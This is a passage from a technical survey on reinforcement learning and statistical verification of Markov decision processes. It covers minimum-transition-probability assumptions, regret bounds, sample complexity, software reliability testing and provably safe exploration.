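Across all nine benchmarks, the policy settled at stage 2 in the median case. The learner's guess for the minimum probability at that stage is 1/4, so the first theorem applies only if every possible transition has at least that probability. On most of these benchmarks, the learner probably found good policies before its guarantee applied. This is possible because a good policy may need only a small part of the system, as in Rabin 3. On the dining philosophers benchmark, the bounds on the probability of success started to converge only around stage 16, long after the policy had settled. Zeroconf is a weak test because the best possible probability of success is 0.00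 to two decimals, so any policy would match it.

The program also differs from the algorithm in the theorems. Palasamudram and colleagues call the theoretical number of simulations astronomically large, so they replaced it with one that grows with the square of k and in proportion to the number of states discovered. The program ends a simulation when no new state has appeared for |S|² steps, and it stops altogether when another stage hardly narrows the bounds.

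These rules make the method practical, but the theorems do not support them. If a rare transition has not yet occurred, the bounds can be as steady as they would be if that transition were impossible. The experiments therefore show that the method can find good policies on these benchmarks, but not that it stops at the right time.

### Guarantees based on rewards and regret

Le, Wagner and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives*, avoid guessing a minimum transition probability. They turn an LTL objective into an average reward that depends on which transitions the learner has seen so far. If a new transition leads out of a set of states that seemed to have no exit, the rewards change. The learner then solves a series of discounted problems. At stage k, the discount factor is 1 − 1/k, the accuracy is 1/k and the allowed error probability is 1/k².

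Le and colleagues prove that, for average rewards, every policy their method produces from some stage on is exactly optimal with probability 1. Palasamudram and colleagues understate this result when they say that the earlier method only brings the value of the policy ever closer to the optimum. Their own guarantee is of the same kind. Their work adds an implementation and a description of that stage in terms of the minimum probability and the gap between policies. Guessing an unknown quantity is also an older idea. Le and colleagues point to the work on R-max, a learning algorithm from 2003, which suggested trying ever larger values of the mixing time.

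In *Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications*, Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani (2024) define the learner's regret in each episode as the difference between the best possible probability of success and that of the policy in use. They prove that total regret over K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average per episode approaches zero. The learner can compute an upper bound on this average and stop when the bound is small enough.

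Palasamudram and colleagues object that a low average regret still allows occasional bad policies. A learner that used a useless policy in episodes 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, and an optimal one otherwise, would have a total regret of at most √K over K episodes but would never stop making mistakes. The bound is also loose. With three states, two actions, episodes of at most ten steps and delta = 0.05, its largest term alone keeps the bound on average regret above 0.1 until about 240 million episodes.

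Even with the stopping rule, Majumdar and colleagues' algorithm needs a minimum transition probability, p_min, as an input. For general LTL objectives, the algorithm uses p_min to learn the transition graph once, at the start, and to identify the sets of states in which the objective holds forever. If p_min is too high, the algorithm may miss a transition out of such a set. Later episodes cannot correct the mistake, because each episode ends as soon as it enters the set. Suppose the missed transition leads to certain failure, and the algorithm chooses this set over an alternative that succeeds 90% of the time. Its regret is then 0.9 in every episode, while the computed bound on its average regret keeps falling towards zero.

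## What the assumption costs in samples and in safety-critical use

Even with a correct minimum transition probability, a learning algorithm needs more samples than it would if it were given the transition graph. Ashok and colleagues measured the difference on 16 benchmarks by running two versions of their algorithm for 30 minutes each. One version was given only the minimum probability, while the other was also given the number of successors of each state-action pair, so it could detect when it had found them all.

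When the algorithm knew the number of successors, its interval for the probability of reaching the goal was narrower than 0.01 on 15 of the 16 benchmarks. With the floor alone, the interval was narrower than 0.1 on only six, and on five it never shrank from its initial width of 1. Nine of the results:

| Benchmark | States | True probability | Width, number of successors known | Width, floor alone |
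|---|---|---|---|---|
| pacman | 498 | 0.551 | 0.0006 | 0.009 |
| zeroconf | 670 | 0.000 | 0.00007 | 0.059 |
| consensus | 272 | 0.108 | 0.009 | 0.171 |
| csma-2-2 | 1,038 | 0.500 | 0.001 | 0.285 |
| ij-10 | 1,023 | 1 | 0 | 0.541 |
| wlan-0 | 2,954 | 1 | 0 | 0.867 |
| philosophers-3 | 956 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| firewire | 83,153 | 0.500 | 0.006 | 1 |
| mdsm-1 | 62,245 | 0.989 | 0.096 | 1 |

The version that assumes only a minimum transition probability made no progress on five benchmarks. On four of them, including firewire and mdsm-1, it did not finish its first batch of 10,000 simulations. Smaller batches let it start computing bounds, but the bounds still did not improve.

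The better-informed version found the exact answer on eight benchmarks, all of which have a true probability of 1. The graph alone determines whether a probability is exactly 1, so the learner did not need precise estimates of the transition probabilities.

To show that a failure is unlikely, a user needs a low upper bound on its probability. Ashok and colleagues also tested four Markov chains, including a model called brp in which the event of interest has probability 0.0004. The upper bound was 0.0023 when the algorithm was given the number of successors and 0.19 when it was given only the minimum transition probability. Knowing the graph is not always enough to get a narrow interval. On another of the chains, which has 41 states, the version given the number of successors visited every state, but its interval still ran from 0.11 to 0.99.

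### Why the comparison overstates the value of the graph

On wlan-0, both versions visited every state, yet the version with only the floor could not raise its lower bound above 0.13. This is partly because the algorithm computes the lower bound as if any leftover probability never reaches the goal, even at a step with only one successor. If 2% is left over at each step, a route of 100 steps has a lower bound of 0.98^100, or about 0.13, although the true probability may be 1.

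Suppose a step has only one observed successor, and the error tolerance for a transition is one in a million. Hoeffding's inequality requires about 17,300 samples to reduce the probability reserved for unseen successors to 2%. If every transition has a probability of at least 0.01, the counting rule requires only 1,375 samples to establish, at the same tolerance, that the step has no other successor. The learner could then stop reserving that probability and compute its bounds as if the graph were known. The algorithm uses the counting rule to find closed sets, but not to improve its bounds in this way.

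The benchmarks also don't show whether users can know the floor in practice. People wrote these models, so the smallest probability can be read from the model file, and the file lists every possible transition. The results show how quickly a learner works when given a correct floor, but not what happens when the real system contains a transition that nobody wrote down.

Ashok and colleagues expect the next difficulty to come from systems whose states are all connected but that rarely show some behaviours. They suggest giving rarely visited parts of an end component a larger share of the error tolerance, so that those parts need fewer visits. The saving would be modest, because the number of visits depends only on the logarithm of the tolerance.

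### How many samples better statistics save

Meggendorfer and colleagues tried to reduce the number of samples needed by improving how the data is analysed. They first ran a standard method, based on Hoeffding's inequality, on a fixed set of samples. They then applied their improved method to a growing part of the same set until the result was at least as precise. Across nine problems, the standard method needed between 2 and 134 times as many samples as the improved one, and more than ten times as many on six of them. The number fell from 5,520 to 754 for consensus, and from 61,140 to 455 for a version of zeroconf with a deadline.

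Only a small part of this saving comes from tighter confidence intervals. Meggendorfer and colleagues calculated how many samples each improvement would save when the learner has to estimate every transition probability to a given precision. Replacing Hoeffding's inequality with either the Clopper-Pearson interval or the Wilson score interval with continuity correction reduced the number of samples by a factor of 1.20 to 1.44. They recommend the Wilson interval, which is based on the normal distribution, for probabilities near one half.

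These factors describe the worst case, a transition that occurs in half of the samples. The saving is much larger for rare transitions. With delta = 0.05, lowering the upper limit for a zero count to 0.001 takes about 1.8 million samples with Hoeffding's inequality and about 3,700 with Clopper-Pearson. But tighter intervals do not reduce the number of samples required by the counting rule, which already uses the exact probability of missing a transition.

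The larger reductions in samples depend on using the graph to find which probabilities the learner can ignore. In an end component, for example, the agent can get from any state to any other with probability 1, whatever the probabilities of the moves inside, so the learner has to estimate only the transitions that leave the component. If a state can be entered only from one other state, the learner can estimate the probability of both steps together instead of each separately. If an action leads to the goal with certainty, the learner can ignore the other actions in that state.

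General improvements of this kind, combined with the tighter intervals, reduced the number of samples needed by a factor of 1.75 on average. When the learner also used the particular goal to discard irrelevant parts of the model, the average factor rose to 91, with a range from 1.6 to 1,579.

A learner that knows only the floor can obtain these savings too, but it has to find the graph first. Meggendorfer and colleagues suggest doing this with the confidence intervals for the observed successors, but their experiments do not measure how many samples this step takes, which can be more than all the later steps need. With a floor of 0.01 and a tolerance of 0.1, ruling out one exit takes 230 samples. The 455 samples used to solve the zeroconf problem would not be enough to rule out one exit from each of two state-action pairs.

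### The samples needed to cover a rare hazard

In safety work, a lower floor covers rarer hazards but requires more samples, which take longer to collect. The table applies the earlier formula to a system with 1,000 state-action pairs and an overall error tolerance of 0.01, assuming the samples are spread evenly over the pairs. The third column gives the collection time for a simulator that produces a million samples a second, and the last column gives the time for 1,000 machines that each produce one sample an hour.

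| Floor | Samples per state-action pair | Simulator | 1,000 real machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1,604 | 2 seconds | 67 days |
| 0.0001 | 207,000 | 3.5 minutes | 24 years |
| 0.000001 | 25 million | 7 hours | 2,900 years |
| 0.000000001 | 32 billion | 1 year | 3.7 million years |

Real systems visit some states more often than others. Suppose a machine enters a backup mode for one hour in every 10,000. Even with a floor of 0.001, ruling out one possible transition out of that mode at 99% confidence takes 4,603 visits, or about 46 million hours of operation, which is about 5,250 years on a single machine. Backup and emergency modes are often where an overlooked failure would do the most damage, and an operator who cannot start the machine in such a mode collects very little data about it.

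A higher floor gives the operator an earlier result, but her guarantee then does not cover failures rarer than the floor.

She might choose the floor according to how long the machine will run. Suppose she accepts an extra failure probability of 0.1 over one year, and only one transition could lie below the floor. The floor must then be at most 0.1/8,760, or about 0.000011. Ruling out transitions above that floor at 95% confidence takes about 262,800 clean hours, the same number that the earlier bound for a year of operation required without a floor.

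A floor therefore saves no samples if it is chosen only to suit a deadline, but it does if the operator has an independent reason to believe that every possible transition is much more likely than that floor.

### Testing for very high reliability

The same arithmetic applies to software testing. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure occurs less than once in a billion hours would take about three billion failure-free hours, or 342,000 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, conclude that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability that life-critical software needs, because they would require far too much testing. They find that reliability growth models, which predict a program's later reliability from its failure history during development, do not avoid the problem.

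Road testing has similar limits. Suppose human drivers cause one fatal crash per 100 million miles. A driverless fleet would need to drive about 300 million miles without a fatal crash to show, at 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher.

Running two separately written programs side by side can reduce the testing needed to show a very low failure rate, but only if the programs fail independently. Butler and Finelli identify this independence as the key assumption of software fault tolerance, and it is hard to test. If each program fails once in 32,000 hours, independence implies that both fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. Showing the rate for each program takes only about 96,000 failure-free hours. But a shared flaw that disables both programs once in ten million hours would make joint failure 100 times more frequent than calculated, and it would appear in 96,000 hours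 of testing only about 1% of the time.

The conclusion is less discouraging for modest targets. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. He warns that standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and that engineers who only follow a standard may miss opportunities to reduce risk. For a target of one failure in 10,000 uses, about 30,000 failure-free tests are enough at 95% confidence, and a computer may be able to run that many overnight.

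#### Splitting a hazard into stages

A model can also help with hazards that develop in stages. Suppose an explosion requires a leak, then a spark, then a failed safety valve. If engineers can test each stage separately, 4,603 trials of a stage without the dangerous outcome show with 99% confidence that its probability is at most 0.001. Multiplying the three limits gives a maximum explosion probability of one in a billion, with 97% confidence, after fewer than 14,000 trials in total.

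This calculation assumes that the explosion cannot happen in any other way. A direct transition from normal operation to explosion, with a probability of one in a million, would make explosions at least 1,000 times as likely as calculated. Trials of the three stages provide no evidence against such a transition. To rule it out, the engineers need to know the graph or a suitable floor. Without either, they would need data from millions of hours of normal operation just to show that its probability is at most one in a million.

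#### Combining tests with confidence in the design

Another approach combines the test record with prior confidence in the design. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure, from her analysis of a machine, that sudden failure is impossible. She does not want to specify how likely the different failure rates are if she is wrong, so she calculates with whichever rate p makes the answer worst. After n clean hours, the probability of a failure within the next H hours is then

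0.1·(1 − p)^n·(1 − (1 − p)^H) / (0.9 + 0.1·(1 − p)^n).

The largest possible value for the following year is 2.6% after one clean year and 0.4% after ten. This method, called conservative Bayesian inference, needs much less data than a confidence limit because most of the assurance comes from the engineer's initial 90% confidence.

However, the largest possible probability of ever failing stays at 10% no matter how long the clean record becomes, because a failure could be so rare that the record is no evidence against it but still be certain to happen eventually. Assuming a minimum probability rules out such rare failures. If every possible failure has a probability of at least 0.001 per hour, one clean year reduces the probability of ever failing to at most 0.002%.

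### When taking a sample can cause an accident

Meggendorfer and colleagues state that their setting lets the learner sample any part of the system, including unsafe states. This is harmless in a simulation, but on a real machine the learner detects a dangerous transition by making it happen. A test long enough to reveal an existing dangerous transition with probability 99% therefore has a 99% chance of causing at least one accident.

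In *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, Moldovan and Abbeel (2012) object that most exploration algorithms assume an agent can always get from any state to any other. Most physical systems would break before such an algorithm had explored them properly. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore require that an agent recalled at a random time be able to return to its home state with at least a chosen probability.

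The agent needs a prior over possible systems to judge this before trying an action. The prior also has to link states, so that experience in one state is evidence about another. A helicopter pilot uses such a link when she practises steering just above the ground, where she can shut the engine down and still land safely.

Moldovan and Abbeel show that an averaged model is not enough for this purpose. Suppose an action either always brings the agent home or never does, and the agent considers both equally likely. In the averaged model, each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, so the agent is certain to get home if it keeps trying. In reality, it has a 50% chance of being stranded. Smoothing a zero count can mislead in the same way, because it gives a small positive probability to a way home that may not exist.

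In another of their examples, the agent is sure that it can return but does not know which of two routes leads home, so exploring is still unsafe. It needs one return policy that works with high probability given its uncertainty, not a different one for each possible system. Deciding whether any policy meets the safety requirement is NP-hard in general, so their algorithm enforces a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The algorithm may reject some safe policies, but it handled grid worlds of up to 50 by 100 cells.

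#### Learning from a safer version of the task

Roderick, Nagarajan and Kolter (2020), in *Provably Safe PAC-MDP Exploration Using Analogies*, require that, with high probability, their agent never takes a dangerous action, however long it runs. This is stricter than requiring a likely return. They point out that a high probability of safety at each step is not enough. An agent with a 0.1% chance of an accident at every step is almost certain to have one within 10,000 steps.

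The agent starts with a set of state-action pairs that it knows to be safe and can move around in without leaving. It also receives a list of analogies between pairs. In the paper's example, a tightrope walker practises on a low rope before crossing between two tall buildings. Each analogy links a pair on the high rope to a pair on the low rope, matches their outcomes and limits the L1 distance between the two distributions. The agent follows the most promising route only when it can establish that the route is safe. Otherwise, it explores safe pairs that provide evidence about that route.

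The agent performs noticeably worse than the best safe policy on a number of steps that is at most polynomial in several quantities, including 1/p_min. The minimum transition probability matters because a set of states is safe forever only if no dangerous transition leads out of it. Suppose the outcomes on the two ropes match one to one, and a certain step on the low rope cannot lead to a fall. If the L1 distance between the two outcome distributions is at most D, the same step on the high rope leads to a fall with probability at most D/2, because L1 distance counts probability moved from one outcome to another twice. If the minimum transition probability is 0.01 and D is below 0.02, the probability of a fall is below the minimum, so it must be zero.

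The walker still has to take hundreds of practice steps, but can now fall without injury. But the guarantee now depends on the analogy. If strong gusts occur only between the buildings, the walker will not encounter them while practicing near the ground, and the distance D will be wrong unless whoever supplied it allowed for wind. The walker cannot check this without stepping onto the high rope.

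Moldovan and Abbeel expect that physical systems typically have some very small chance of an unlucky sequence of events that breaks them, so many may contain no permanently safe set. If so, the initial safe set that Roderick and colleagues require may not exist, and a floor high enough to be useful would hide the problem by excluding those events. Limiting the probability of an accident within a fixed time would then be more realistic than guaranteeing permanent safety.

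#### Using known safe actions and a time limit

The method in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning using Entropy Regularizer* (Mazumdar, Wisniewski and Bujorianu, 2026) needs no minimum transition probability. It keeps the probability that the agent enters an unsafe state before reaching its goal to at most p. For each state, the user must supply an action that leads directly to an unsafe state with probability at most p/T, where T is the maximum length of an episode. A user who knows which states the agent must pass through before it can reach an unsafe one needs to supply such actions only for those states.

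The agent begins with a policy based on these actions. It switches to a learned policy only when its confidence intervals show that the new policy meets the safety limit. These intervals include every state as a possible next state, so a zero count never removes a transition. For a transition with no observations in N samples, the upper limit is

14·L/(3N), where L = ln(2·|X|·|A|·K/delta),

with |X| states, |A| actions and K planned episodes. In their test problem, with five states, two actions and delta = 0.01, planning for 10,000 episodes would give a limit of about 78/N, compared with 3/N under the rule of three. The method has to allow for many transitions and episodes at once, and it adds further safety margins. In this case, the agent would need more than 4,000 samples of each pair that the learned policy uses before it could switch, even though p is as high as 0.5.

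Because every episode is short, small remaining probabilities do little harm and the agent never has to prove that a transition is impossible. Mazumdar and colleagues derive the maximum length T from the fact that every episode ends with probability 1, but this does not follow in general. An episode with a one in ten chance of ending at each step ends with probability 1 but has no maximum length. The user therefore has to know T from another source.

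Specifying the safe actions also requires a lot of prior knowledge. If the probability of an accident in an episode of up to 100 steps must be at most 0.001, each action must lead to an unsafe state with probability at most 0.00001. Establishing this by testing would take about 300,000 samples of each action without reaching an unsafe state, so in practice the user has to know it from the system's design.

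### What a simulator can and cannot supply

A simulator removes the danger of sampling, and the operator can start it in any state. In the earlier example of a backup mode, she can run the 4,603 tests directly instead of waiting 46 million hours for them to occur.

If the simulator uses explicit probabilities, she can also speed up the search for rare failures with importance sampling. For example, she can raise a failure's probability from one in a billion per step to 0.01 in the simulator, then give each simulated failure a correspondingly smaller weight in the result. This can estimate the effect of very rare events from a few thousand runs. It works only for transitions that the simulator already contains, because multiplying a probability of 0 by any factor still gives 0.

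Engineers can also speed up failures in physical tests, for instance by running a machine at a higher temperature. If heat makes a failure 100 times as frequent, the test needs 30 million hours instead of three billion. But the engineers must know that factor, and it applies only to failures that heat causes.

To apply a simulator result to the real machine, the operator still needs real data. Let m be the probability that the machine, from the normal state, takes a transition missing from the simulator. If she built the simulator before collecting the log, she specified this event in advance, so the rule of three applies. After 1,000 real hours with no such transition, m is at most 0.003 at 95% confidence, so the error bound Hm again excludes nothing once H reaches 334 hours. More simulator runs would not improve this limit, which depends only on the real log.
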